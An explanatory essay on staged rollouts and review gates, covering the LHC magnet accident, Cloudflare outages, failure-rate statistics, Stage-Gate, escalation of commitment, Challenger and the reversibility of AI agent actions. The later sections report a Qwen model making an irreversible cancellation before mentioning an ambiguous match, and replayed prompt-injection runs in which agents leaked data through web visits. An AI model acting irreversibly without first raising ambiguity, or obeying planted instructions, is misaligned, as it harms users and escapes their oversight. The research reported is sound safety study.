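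The first beams circulated in the Large Hadron Collider on 10 September 2008. Nine days later, engineers were raising the current in one sector towards 9,300 amperes, the last such test before they could clear the whole ring to run at 5 TeV. At about 8,700 amperes, an electrical joint between two magnets failed, according to CERN Courier's *The subtle side of superconductivity* (2010). Within a second, an electric arc punctured the vessel that held the liquid helium coolant. The escaping helium expanded with enough force to tear magnets from their anchors in the concrete floor. The damage covered about 750 metres, and physics experiments started more than a year late. CERN (2008) reported that nobody had been at risk.

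The joint should have had a resistance below 0.6 billionths of an ohm, but CERN's engineers later estimated it at about 220 billionths. A current I through a resistance R produces I²R watts of heat, so the joint gave off about 11 watts at 7,000 amperes, and it survived an earlier test at that current. At 8,700 amperes the same resistance would have produced only about 17 watts. But this time the joint warmed up, which increased its resistance, which in turn produced more heat. In less than a second it was giving off nearly 9,000 watts.

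The protection system could not have given an early warning, because it cut the current only when the voltage across the connections reached 1 volt, and the bad joint produced about two thousandths of a volt before the runaway.

A better measurement at the lower current could have revealed the fault. During the test at 7,000 amperes, thermometers had recorded a rise of 0.04 degrees near the joint, but staff recognised what it meant only after the accident. Bailey, Bellesia and colleagues, in *Methods to Detect Faulty Splices in the Superconducting Magnet System*, describe how CERN then developed a test based on this kind of temperature rise. Engineers held the current at 5,000 and then 7,000 amperes for an hour each and measured how quickly the helium warmed. They could detect one or two watts of extra heat in a stretch of more than 200 metres.

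In the sectors they tested this way, they found no more bad joints between magnets, but they found two inside magnets, with resistances of about 100 and 50 billionths of an ohm. Both magnets had already passed tests at full current, individually and as part of their sectors, according to CERN's *Follow up of the incident of 19 September 2008 at the LHC* (2008). Those tests had shown only that the joints could withstand full current at the time, whereas the heat measurements detected their high resistance at a lower, safer current. CERN replaced both magnets, although these joints were less dangerous than the one that failed because the protection system could cut the current inside a magnet within a second.

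### What lower currents could not show

The investigation also exposed a defect that no measurement of a cold sector in normal operation would reveal. The superconducting cables between the magnets are in contact with copper, which carries the current if a cable warms up and stops superconducting. It has to do so for minutes, because the current in a sector dies away slowly. If the copper has a gap at a joint where solder is also missing, the cable has to carry the current alone and can melt within seconds. As long as the cable is superconducting, the copper is not needed and the gap has no effect.

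To find such gaps, engineers had to warm up a sector until the cables lost their superconductivity, then measure the resistance. They did this at room temperature in five of the eight sectors and repaired the worst joints. In the other three they measured at 80 degrees above absolute zero, which was much less accurate, so they could not rule out defects up to 70 millimetres long. CERN therefore limited the beams to 3.5 TeV, half the design energy. Its engineers calculated that at the lower current even a defect of that size would not cause runaway heating.

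In CERN's *LHC to run at 3.5 TeV for early part of 2009-2010 run* (2009), the laboratory's director said that starting at this energy would let the operators gain experience running the machine safely. CERN expected to raise the energy later in the run. Symmetry's *CERN's new LHC plan* (2010) reported that by February 2010 CERN had decided to stay at 3.5 TeV for up to two years and then shut the machine down to prepare it for 7 TeV. The operators could learn a great deal about the beams at 3.5 TeV, but very little about whether the copper would cope with twice the current. To prepare the joints for the higher current, the engineers planned to resolder an estimated 10 to 15% of them and attach an extra piece of copper across all 10,000 or so.

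CERN also prepared for problems it might have missed. It designed a monitoring system sensitive enough to detect a single bad joint, and planned a 40-fold increase in the area of the openings through which helium could escape. The old openings were too small because the designers had not foreseen such a large leak. A team that raises exposure in steps needs this kind of protection, because the next step can always fail in a way that the earlier ones did not reveal.

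### Releasing software to a few users first

In a canary release, a software company might send 1% of requests to the new version and the rest to the old one. If the new version does no worse, the company sends it more. Both versions run at the same time, so a busy day or a network fault affects both and does not distort the comparison.

If the new version does worse, the company can switch its traffic back within minutes, so most failures do little harm. But switching back does not recall a sent email or restore files that an AI agent has deleted.

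Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects traffic for many websites, released its software this way for years. According to *Code Orange* (2026), the company's two posts about its outages and the repairs, each team defines in advance how it will measure success, how the release will proceed and what will happen if it fails. New software goes to Cloudflare's own employees first, then to a growing percentage of customers, starting with those on free plans. If the measurements get worse at any stage, the system automatically restores the old version.

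Cloudflare did not apply these precautions to changes in configuration, the settings and data files that control how software behaves. A configuration change reached 90% of its servers within seconds. The company valued this speed because it often has to respond to attacks.

On 18 November 2025, an automatic update to Cloudflare's bot-detection system sent out a data file that the company's software could not handle. The network had serious failures for about two hours and ten minutes. On 5 December, staff changed a security tool to protect customers from a newly discovered weakness in React, a popular programming framework. This made 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network unavailable for about 25 minutes. In both cases, the faulty code had been running harmlessly until it received input that its programmers had assumed would never occur.

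The company also found it hard to roll back its changes. A rollback procedure is of little use if it depends on the system that has failed, and Cloudflare's staff normally reach their tools through the company's own security products, which locked some of them out during the outages. In November, many customers could not log in to change their settings, because the login page relied on a Cloudflare service that was down.

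On 1 May 2026 Cloudflare announced that it had finished the repairs. A new system called Snapstone releases each configuration change gradually, monitors the results and reverses the change if they are bad. A server that receives a file it cannot read is supposed to keep using the previous one. Staff now have backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using it in April.

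All this is the company's own account. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Launches "Code Orange"*, a trade-press report on the plan, restates it without adding independent evidence. Cloudflare says the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it, which is plausible but hard for an outsider to check. It also says configuration changes "in most cases" no longer take effect everywhere at once, so there are still exceptions. Releases also often overlap, with more than 50 in a week on one system, and when two changes spread at the same time it can be hard to tell which caused a problem.

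### How much a small exposure can reveal

Suppose a new version handles n requests without a failure. If each request independently has a probability p of failing, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean requests the failure rate is probably below 1%, and after 30,000 it is probably below 1 in 10,000. More exactly, if the rate were higher than 3/n, a run as clean as this would happen less than 5% of the time.

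A team can use the same formula to decide how long to stay at a given level. These are the chances that a fault will appear at least once:

| Fault affects | 10,000 requests | 30,000 requests | 1,000,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 request in 10,000 | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 request in 100,000 | 10% | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 1 request in 1,000,000 | 1% | 3% | 63% |

If a service receives a million requests an hour, a release to 1% of traffic handles 10,000 of them. Testing for one hour would leave a 37% chance of missing a fault that affects 1 request in 10,000, and testing for three hours would reduce this to 5%. A fault that affects one request in a million would almost certainly go unnoticed, then cause about one failure an hour at full traffic.

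The rule also limits the size of the next step. After n clean trials, the next m could still contain up to about 3m/n failures on average. A tenfold increase in exposure therefore risks about 30 failures, while doubling it risks about 6. If 30 failed page loads are tolerable but 30 wrong payments are not, the payment system needs smaller steps. Continuous monitoring can reduce the number of failures by letting the team stop the release after the first few.

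Small numbers of trials say very little. CERN had seen nothing like the accident in the powering tests of the LHC's other seven sectors. If each sector counts as one independent trial, seven passes are still compatible with a failure chance of up to 35% for the eighth. (The approximation 3/n is too rough here, and the exact bound is 1 − 0.05¹ᐟⁿ.)

A failure also has to be noticeable. If 0.1% of requests already fail for other reasons, 10,000 requests will include about ten failures, and an eleventh won't stand out. A new fault that affects one request in 10,000 would raise the failure rate from 0.10% to 0.11%. To detect that rise 95% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the team would need about 1.1 million requests instead of 30,000. If the new fault produces a distinctive error message, the team can count those messages separately, and 30,000 requests are enough.

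The trials have to be independent as well. If 50 employees make 10,000 requests and the fault depends on a user's account settings, the test is closer to 50 trials than to 10,000. The rule then gives an upper limit of 6%, not 0.03%.

### Faults that a small exposure misses

The 3/n bound applies only to more trials under the same conditions, and raising exposure changes the conditions. The joint at the LHC might have passed a hundred tests at 7,000 amperes and still failed on the way to 8,700, because the threshold for failure lay somewhere between the two currents. A reactor also has a threshold, but operators can locate it from the neutron count, which rises as the reactor approaches it. Before moving to a higher level, a team should therefore look for a measurement that changes well before failure, as the temperature did at the LHC.

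Effects of scale are similar, except that the load accumulates in something all users share. Suppose a database is running at 60% of its capacity and a new version of a program makes twice as many queries as the old one. With 1% of users on the new version, the load rises to 60.6%, and with 10% it rises to 66%. There may be no errors until about two-thirds of users have moved, when the database reaches its limit, so a team that counts only errors may get no earlier warning. Measuring queries per user would let the team predict the problem on the first day, using the kind of extrapolation that NRC inspectors look for at 25% power. TSB's small pilot could have supported such a forecast only if staff had measured the load each tester created on systems like the ones customers would use.

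Some faults appear only under rare conditions, such as a leap day, a power cut or a malformed file. Cloudflare's faulty code had presumably passed its own staged release because nothing in that release triggered the fault. Increasing the traffic does little to reveal a fault that depends on the date, and a three-hour release will usually miss one that appears only at the end of the month.

Reactor engineers deal with this by causing rare events on purpose. The NRC's list of tests at 25% power includes a loss of outside electricity, a dropped control rod and a shutdown from outside the control room. At Watts Bar 2, the final test was a sudden loss of half the electrical load at full power. These tests carry some risk, and the IAEA advises against any test that nobody has analysed and found safe. A software team could similarly feed damaged files to a new version, or disconnect a data centre,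 while only 1% of users depend on that version.

The first users may also differ from later ones. Employees know how the product is supposed to work, and customers on free plans may never use the features that large companies pay for. If a fault affects only one of those features, a million requests from free customers will not reveal it. When the release reaches the first paying customers, that feature still has no successful trials, so the team should start again with a small share of them. It could instead choose its first users at random from every group, which would give better evidence sooner but expose some of its most critical customers to the earliest faults.

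## Deciding at the gate whether to continue

When a stage ends, the reviewer compares the result with a written prediction and with thresholds set before the work began. Even a result that passes its threshold can be a reason to change the next stage.

Suppose the records office counts 7 wrong or missing appointments at Northside, the first clinic to move to the new appointment system, and no lost urgent ones. The limit was 8, so the stage passes. The reviewer then works through five steps:

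1. **Check the evidence.** The reviewer confirms that the records office checked all ten days and asks whether any results have yet to arrive.
2. **Compare it with the prediction.** The total is close to the predicted 5. But five of the 7 errors involved repeat bookings, such as weekly physiotherapy, which the old system rarely got wrong.
3. **Ask what the difference says about later steps.** Northside made only 60 repeat bookings in the ten days. Riverside, the next clinic, makes about 900. At the same error rate it would have about 75 errors from this cause alone.
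4. **Revise the plan.** The team could repair repeat bookings first, or move a clinic that makes few of them.
5. **Choose what to do.** The reviewer picks one of the five decisions below.

| Decision | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Continue | The result matches the prediction, or the reviewer can explain the difference, and the next stage leaves a safe way on. |
| Change | The work so far is sound, but the evidence undermines part of the remaining plan. |
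| Hold | The evidence is incomplete or contradictory, and the work can wait safely while more arrives. |
| Go back | The present state does more harm than the earlier one, and returning is still possible. |
| Stop | The remaining benefits no longer justify the remaining costs and risks. |

The reviewer should choose "change" here. Five errors are too few for a precise estimate, but even at the low end of a 95% confidence interval, Riverside would have about 25 errors, more than the 20 at which Northside would have returned to its old system.

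Reviewers who decide as a group can overlook what only one of them knows. *Information distribution, utilization, and decisions by new product development teams* reports that team members tended to use shared information and neglect critical information that only one of them had, which led to worse decisions about continuing projects. A simple precaution is to have each reviewer write down their evidence and preferred decision before the discussion.

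### What one good stage says about the next

Suppose that, before the first stage, the reviewer thought there was a 70% chance that the new system was as good as the old one and a 30% chance that it made twice as many errors. A good system passes Northside's test 93% of the time and a bad one 33% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is good, given that it passed, is

(0.70 × 0.93) / (0.70 × 0.93 + 0.30 × 0.33) ≈ 0.87

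The pass raises the reviewer's confidence from 70% to 87%. A failure would have lowered it to about 20%, because a good system rarely fails this test.

The 87% applies to Northside. Let s be the probability that whatever made the system good or bad at Northside will also decide the matter at the next clinic. Otherwise, the next clinic is a fresh case with the original 70% chance. Confidence in the next clinic is then 0.87s + 0.70(1 − s):

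| Chance that the same conditions decide both results (s) | Confidence in the next clinic |
|---|---|
| 100% | 87% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 20% | 73% |
| 0% | 70% |

The reviewer can't calculate s from a formula but can estimate it by listing what the two stages share and what is new. Two clinics might have the same software and trainers but different staff, patients and types of booking. The same reasoning applies to bad results. If Northside had failed because of a broken network cable, the failure would be weak evidence about Riverside.

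### Stage-Gate and the evidence for it

The best-known gate procedure in business is Stage-Gate, which Robert Cooper, a researcher on product development, created in the 1980s. In *The Stage‐Gate Idea to Launch System*, Cooper describes a series of stages, typically five, with a gate before each one. The stages usually run from a quick assessment of an idea through a business case, development and testing to launch. In each stage, specialists in marketing, engineering, manufacturing and finance gather information in parallel. At the gate, managers decide whether to fund the next stage or end the project. They may start with a checklist of requirements that every project must meet, then score the remaining projects on qualities such as market size and expected profit.

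Cooper writes that these systems improve success rates, but much of the evidence comes from surveys. University at Buffalo's *Decision Gate 4*, part of a guide for product developers, cites a survey of 105 business units that identified four best practices, one of which was having tough gates at which projects are actually killed. Such surveys rely on firms' own reports of their methods and results, and managers at a successful firm may describe its gates more favourably than they deserve. A firm with good gates may also have better engineers, and a survey cannot show how the same projects would have done without gates. In a question-and-answer session published by Sopheon, which sells innovation-management software, Cooper said that confounding factors make it hard to connect success with new products to a business's overall performance.

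Cooper has also long complained that many gates never stop anything. The Buffalo guide describes firms whose supposed gates are mostly progress reviews, so projects rarely end there. Gupta, Smits and Weig (2017), of the consultancy McKinsey, similarly write, without giving figures, that traditional gates rarely delay or halt funding, so participants have little incentive to prepare for a real decision. Cooper recommends "gates with teeth", which means tougher criteria, continuous tracking to spot troubled projects early, and regular reviews that rank all of a firm's projects against each other. The ranking makes it easier to stop a mediocre project, because managers can see which better project would get the money.

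A low stopping rate does not prove that gates are weak, since a firm may have rejected its worst ideas earlier. But many products fail after launch. Schmidt (1996), in *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process*, collects surveys that found failure rates of 35% for 1976–1981 and 42% for 1985–1989. A firm could test its gates by counting how many of its failed products had missed their predictions at a gate and continued anyway.

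Other critics think gates slow down learning. *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, from the product developers' association PDMA, argues that Stage-Gate suited a time when development was expensive and markets moved slowly. Firms can now use AI to build and test a prototype in days, so the article recommends designing gates to speed up learning rather than to optimise investment decisions. Cooper had already revised the system to answer complaints about bureaucracy. His later versions have leaner gates, fewer steps for small projects, and stages in which the team repeatedly builds something, shows it to customers and revises it.

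The two sides disagree less than they seem to. When a prototype takes two days and harms nobody, a team can build several without asking permission, but a gate before the firm orders factory equipment is still worth the delay.

### Money already spent

One explanation from psychology for why gates so seldom stop projects is escalation of commitment, in which people may put more resources into a failing course of action because they chose it. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, asked 240 business students to act as a manager investing a company's money. Some chose which of two divisions to fund, learned how it had performed, and then made a second investment. Others made only the second decision and were told that someone else had made the first. After bad results, students who had made the first choice invested more than those who had not.

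Schmidt tested the idea over a series of gates. He recruited 285 business people from executive MBA programmes to manage an imaginary project to develop a car sensor. Some chose the product themselves, and others took it over from a predecessor. For some it was a radical innovation, and for others a minor improvement. Management wanted a profitable product with a 30% market share, and everyone received the same worsening figures:

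| | First review | Second review | Third review, after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market share | 28% | 24% | 19% |
| Annual profit | $2.2 million | $0.7 million | −$1.5 million |
| Already spent | $0.5 million | $3.7 million | $15.7 million |
| Cost of continuing | $3.2 million | $12.0 million | $0.25 million |

The figures for the first two reviews were forecasts. At the second review, the manager had to decide whether to spend $12 million on a product expected to earn $0.7 million a year. At that rate, it would take about 17 years to recover the money. The $3.7 million already spent should not affect the decision, because it is gone either way.

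Participants were generally more willing to continue if they had chosen the project or if the product was highly innovative. Commitment generally fell as the figures got worse, but the effects of these two factors did not weaken. Schmidt was surprised that it made no difference whether the forecasts came from a source with a good or bad record. In *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, Schmidt and Calantone describe a similar experiment comparing an innovative product with an incremental one. They were concerned that excitement about a new idea makes managers reluctant to end the project.

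Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, found little sign of it among 365 people in seven comparisons involving advertising and product design. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated Staw's experiment with 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, reports partial support for Staw. Escalation therefore seems to depend on circumstances, and Staw's result alone is weak evidence that any particular board will escalate.

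The amount spent may also matter less than how close the project is to completion. Conlon and Garland varied both in five experiments and found that people were much more willing to continue a nearly finished project, while the money already spent had almost no effect. Being nearly finished can be a good reason to continue, since little may be left to pay, but not if the finished product will lose money, as in Schmidt's third review.

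One remedy is to have someone other than the person who started the project decide whether to continue it. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support for it (*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*). The original manager can still supply information. A reviewer who cannot hand over the decision might ask whether they would take on the project today, at its remaining cost, if they had just inherited it.

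### Near misses and the Challenger disaster

Escalation leads people to persist after bad results. They can also mistake a bad result for a good one, particularly when luck prevented any harm. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a manager whose space mission had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by chance. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. In further experiments, people who learned of earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who did not. They felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

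The space shuttle is a well-known example from NASA's own history. Its booster rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The designers expected no gas to reach the rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, gas eroded one of them, and more damage appeared on later flights, though the shuttle returned safely each time. In July 1985 NASA made the damage a formal constraint on launching, then waived it for six flights in a row.

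On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's boosters, advised against launching Challenger the next morning because cold makes the rubber seals in the booster joints less effective. Their managers overruled them. A joint failed soon after ignition, and all seven crew members died.

The shuttle returned from all 24 flights before the Challenger disaster, but on several of them gas reached the O-rings, which the design had predicted would not happen. A reviewer who checked only whether the shuttle came back would have counted those flights as successes. Officials had noted that the erosion reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test, and called this a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, objected that the design allowed for no erosion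 at all. He saw the damage as a sign that something was wrong and thought nobody could infer safety from it.

The earlier flights also provided evidence about the effect of cold. In the discussion before the launch, participants compared only the damaged flights, whose temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F (12°C to 24°C) and showed no clear pattern. The commission later included the undamaged flights and found O-ring damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

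Challenger's launch was also far colder than any before it. Investigators estimated the temperature of the failed joint at about 28°F (−2°C), 25°F below the previous coldest. In the clinic example's terms, s was low, so the earlier safe flights gave little reason for confidence about this one.

The way a report describes a near miss can influence how people react to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied choices about hurricanes and offshore drilling. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. A gate report should therefore state what prevented the harm and whether anyone can count on it next time.

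### Looking at the data more than once

Looking at results repeatedly can mislead even a reviewer without these biases. If the Northside team reran the ten-day trial after each failure and stopped at the first pass, a system with twice the old error rate would have about an 87% chance of passing within five independent trials.

Clinical researchers face a similar problem when they check a trial's results while it is still running. They commonly declare a difference between two treatments if a result at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no real difference. This allows a 5% chance of a false alarm at a single look. If five looks each used independent data, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. In a running trial, each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree and the overall chance is about 14%.

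Statisticians correct for this with group sequential rules, which set a stricter standard at each look so that the overall chance stays at 5%. The test statistic Z is the observed difference divided by its standard error. A single look requires Z to be above 1.96 or below −1.96. For five equally spaced looks, Stuart Pocock's rule uses the same limit of 2.41 each time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's rule starts much higher and falls, with a limit of 2.04 × √(5/k) at look k:

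| Look | Pocock: limit for Z | Pocock: equivalent threshold | O'Brien–Fleming: limit for Z | O'Brien–Fleming: equivalent threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

Pocock's rule makes it easier to stop early, but a trial that runs to the end needs about 23% more participants than a trial with one look to have the same 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The O'Brien–Fleming rule needs only about 3% more, but almost no result will stop the trial at the first look.

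The choice depends on which mistake does more damage. A company that wants to declare a new version better can wait, so the O'Brien–Fleming rule suits it. A team checking whether the version is corrupting customers' files should accept more false alarms, since each may mean only an hour's pause. Either way, the team has to choose the rule before the first look. These limits assume five equally spaced looks, though later methods allow the timing to vary.

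### When people approve almost everything

Some of the best measurements of how carefully people review frequent requests come from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running software. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

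A high approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of requests. Measuring attention requires knowing which requests should be refused.

Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

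These results are much stronger evidence of inattention than the 97%, but they have limits. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random, so the fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect differences between the people or tasks in long and short sessions. The company was also arguing for replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, which it says blocked 89% of the same commands.

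Users treat whole plans differently from small decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. This fits the idea that people think harder about a few substantial decisions than about a stream of small ones. But a user may reject a plan because it misses a feature or uses the wrong tool, so the figure doesn't show how many dangerous plans people would catch.

Some users avoid permission requests. In June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. An organisation that adds gates should expect some of its staff to look for similar shortcuts.

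An organisation can measure how attentive its own gate reviewers are in the same way, by occasionally giving them a report with a known serious fault and counting how often they notice it. It has to withdraw the report before anyone acts on it.

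## Steps that cannot be undone

A reviewer at a gate can make one of five decisions, including "go back", but going back is impossible after some steps. How reversible a step is depends on how much it would cost to reverse, how long that would take, and who would bear the remaining loss.

Northside, the clinic in the earlier example, can return to its old appointment system in four hours at little cost until the old licence expires on 31 December. After that, it would have to buy and install a system again. If a patient misses an urgent appointment because of a fault in the new system, the clinic can book another one, but any harm to the patient from the delay may be permanent. A plan that simply labels the move "reversible" hides these differences. It should give the deadline for going back and identify the people who would not be helped by it.

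### Grades of reversibility

Researchers proposed several ways to grade the actions of AI agents in 2026. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes, and Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, grade only actions that change something and give each a score from 0 to 1. The three schemes match fairly well:

| Grade | Example | Waghmare and Sufi | Zhai and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
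|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a file | R0 | Idempotent | Not graded |
| Exact undo | Creating a file that nobody else has opened | R1 | Reversible | Up to 1 |
| Compensation | Booking a ticket that has a cancellation fee | R2 | Compensable | Between 0 and 1 |
| Difficult recovery | Making a change that only another person can reverse | R3 | No separate class | No separate class |
| No remedy | Publishing private data | R4 | Irreversible | 0 |

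According to Waghmare and Sufi, exact undo requires a complete record of the earlier state, the authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and certainty that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A log of every change may meet the first requirement but not the other two.

Under the suggested policy, an agent may take R0 actions freely and R1 actions if it notifies the user afterwards. It must ask before taking R2 actions unless they fall within a budget approved in advance, and it must ask before every R3 action. It may never take an R4 action on its own, though a person can authorise one.

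These grades do not measure how serious a mistake would be, so a reviewer has to consider both seriousness and reversibility. A thank-you note sent by mistake rarely matters, even though nobody can unsend it, while a payment sent to the wrong account may ruin someone before the bank returns it.

Kang and colleagues score a sequence of actions by its least reversible step. If nine steps score 1 and the tenth scores 0, the whole sequence scores 0, whereas an average would give 0.9 and hide the step that matters most.

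Being able to undo an action helps only if someone learns that it needs undoing. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) found that agents acted more readily when the action was reversible, but seldom told the user about the problem. In one test with an irreversible action, a Qwen model often made a cancellation and only then mentioned that another record also matched the request.

### How reliable the grades are

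Waghmare and Sufi graded 536 tools that AI agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. They judged that 333 had no effect and 115 were irreversible. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions in batches, and settled on a grade for 148. Of these grades, 75 matched the originals, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient.

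Nobody had established the correct answers, so this does not mean the original grades were right half the time. The reviewer was also one of the paper's two authors. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might notice a change or who could reverse it. At least one of the AI model's suggestions was wrong, because it graded a search tool as having no effect when the tool could write its results to a file.

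Many tools also come with hints from their makers about whether they only read data or might destroy it. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into grades for 481 tools and found that 118 differed from their own grades. An agent relying on the hints could have used 20 tools without the approval that Waghmare and Sufi's grades required, and would have needed approval for 41 others that their grades allowed without it. The grades differ partly because the hints cannot indicate whether an action can be compensated for.

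The name of an action is often not enough to tell whether it can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a web page, closed the tab, then reopened it to try to recover the text. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three browsers restored text from a rich-text editor. Whether closing a tab loses work therefore depends on the browser and the page.

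The grade can also depend on earlier actions. Visiting a web page is usually harmless, but an agent that has read private data could leak it in the address it requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs, including some in which attackers had planted instructions for the agent. They could identify the harmful action in 29 successful attacks. A rule that treated web visits as possible leaks once the agent had read data would have stopped all 29 for approval, while a rule that only distinguished reading from writing would have stopped 18. In harmless runs, the stricter rule raised approval requests from 1,895 to 1,904. The test used recordings, so it does not show what users would have approved.

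It makes sense to treat an unfamiliar action as irreversible until someone has tested a way to undo it. Waghmare and Sufi's software does this by default.

### Flaws that a gate finds too late

In the 60-step example, gates that find and repair 90% of flaws give a 94% chance of finishing without a flaw. Suppose a fifth of the flaws cannot be repaired once the executor has carried out the step. The gates then repair 90% of the rest, or 72% of all flaws. Each step now has a 0.28% chance of leaving a lasting flaw, so the chance of finishing without one falls to 0.9972⁶⁰, or about 85%.

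Better observation can recover only a little of this loss. Even if the gates found every flaw, the chance would rise to just 89%, because the reviewer would find the irreparable flaws too late to fix them. A review before the irreversible steps could recover much more. If it caught half of the irreparable flaws and the ordinary gates still caught 90% of the rest, the chance would be about 90%. Catching 90% of the irreparable flaws would return the chance to 94%.

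The reviewer cannot see a step's outcome before it happens, so catching 90% of its flaws in advance may be unrealistic. But the review can be more thorough if it covers only a few steps. If 12 of the 60 steps are irreversible, the reviewer can spend five times as long on each as in a review of all 60.

### The value of waiting to learn

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied the similar problem of whether to develop wild land when the future benefits of preserving it are uncertain. A planner who ignores the chance of learning more will undervalue preservation, because development can be postponed but not undone.

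Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar conclusion, using the example of destroying forests to build a ring road around Paris. Planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they care only about the average result.

Suppose a commitment gains 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 120 otherwise. Committing now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12 on average, so a planner who could only accept or refuse should accept. But if a pilot costing 5 would reveal whether the commitment will succeed, the planner could run the pilot first and commit only if it predicts success. That plan would be worth 0.6 × 100 − 5 = 55 on average.

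Real pilots sometimes give the wrong answer. If the pilot is right with probability q in both the good and the bad case, and the planner commits only after a good result, the plan is worth

60q − 48(1 − q) − 5

| Accuracy of the pilot | Value with the pilot | Value of committing now |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55 | 12 |
| 90% | 44 | 12 |
| 80% | 33 | 12 |
| 70% | 23 | 12 |
| 60% | 11.8 | 12 |

A pilot with 80% accuracy is still very valuable, but one with 60% accuracy is worth slightly less than it costs. Below about 56%, even a bad result should not change the planner's mind, so the 5 spent on the pilot would be wasted.

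Delaying a commitment to run a pilot can also make the commitment worth less if the planner later goes ahead, perhaps because a competitor has entered the market. Waiting is still better if this loss is less than about 72 with a perfect pilot, or about 38 with one that is 80% accurate.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that an investor should commit to an irreversible investment only when deferring it costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. In the example, perfect information is worth 48 (60 minus 12), so it is well worth paying 5 for it.

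Greater risk makes waiting more valuable. If the possible gain rises to 140 and the possible loss to 180, committing now is still worth 12 on average, but running the perfect pilot first is worth 79, up from 55. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, notes that most business investment is irreversible and can be delayed, which makes it especially sensitive to risk.

Waiting has no such value if the planner will learn nothing in the meantime. If the only way to find out whether a step works is to commit to it fully, as with some surgery, delay just postpones the same risk.

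The economists' result is also less general when the planner can choose how much to commit. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that irreversibility favours caution in more cases than economists had generally recognised, but finds that the effect fails when people have a strong enough preference for spreading benefits evenly over time.

### When waiting is the irreversible choice

Doing nothing can also close off options. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, consider a lake polluted by nutrients that make algae grow. If the pollution stops early enough, the trout may recover. If it continues too long, another species may replace them, and the trout may never return even if the water becomes clean. A town can stop treating its waste if it later learns that the lake was in no danger, but starting treatment after the trout have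 disappeared may not bring them back.

Suppose treatment costs 20 in the first year and a total of 40 over all later years. There is a 30% chance that the lake is in danger. If it is, even one year without treatment would destroy the trout for good, a loss of 150. After a year of research, the town will know whether the lake is in danger.

If the town had to choose a permanent policy now, it would leave the waste untreated, because that has an expected cost of 0.3 × 150 = 45, while permanent treatment costs 60. But it can treat the waste for one year and continue only if the research shows a danger. This costs 20 + 0.3 × 40 = 32 on average, so the town should begin treatment at once. The research saves an average of 28 if the town has treated its waste during that year, but nothing if it has not, because by the time the results arrive the trout have either been lost or were never in danger.

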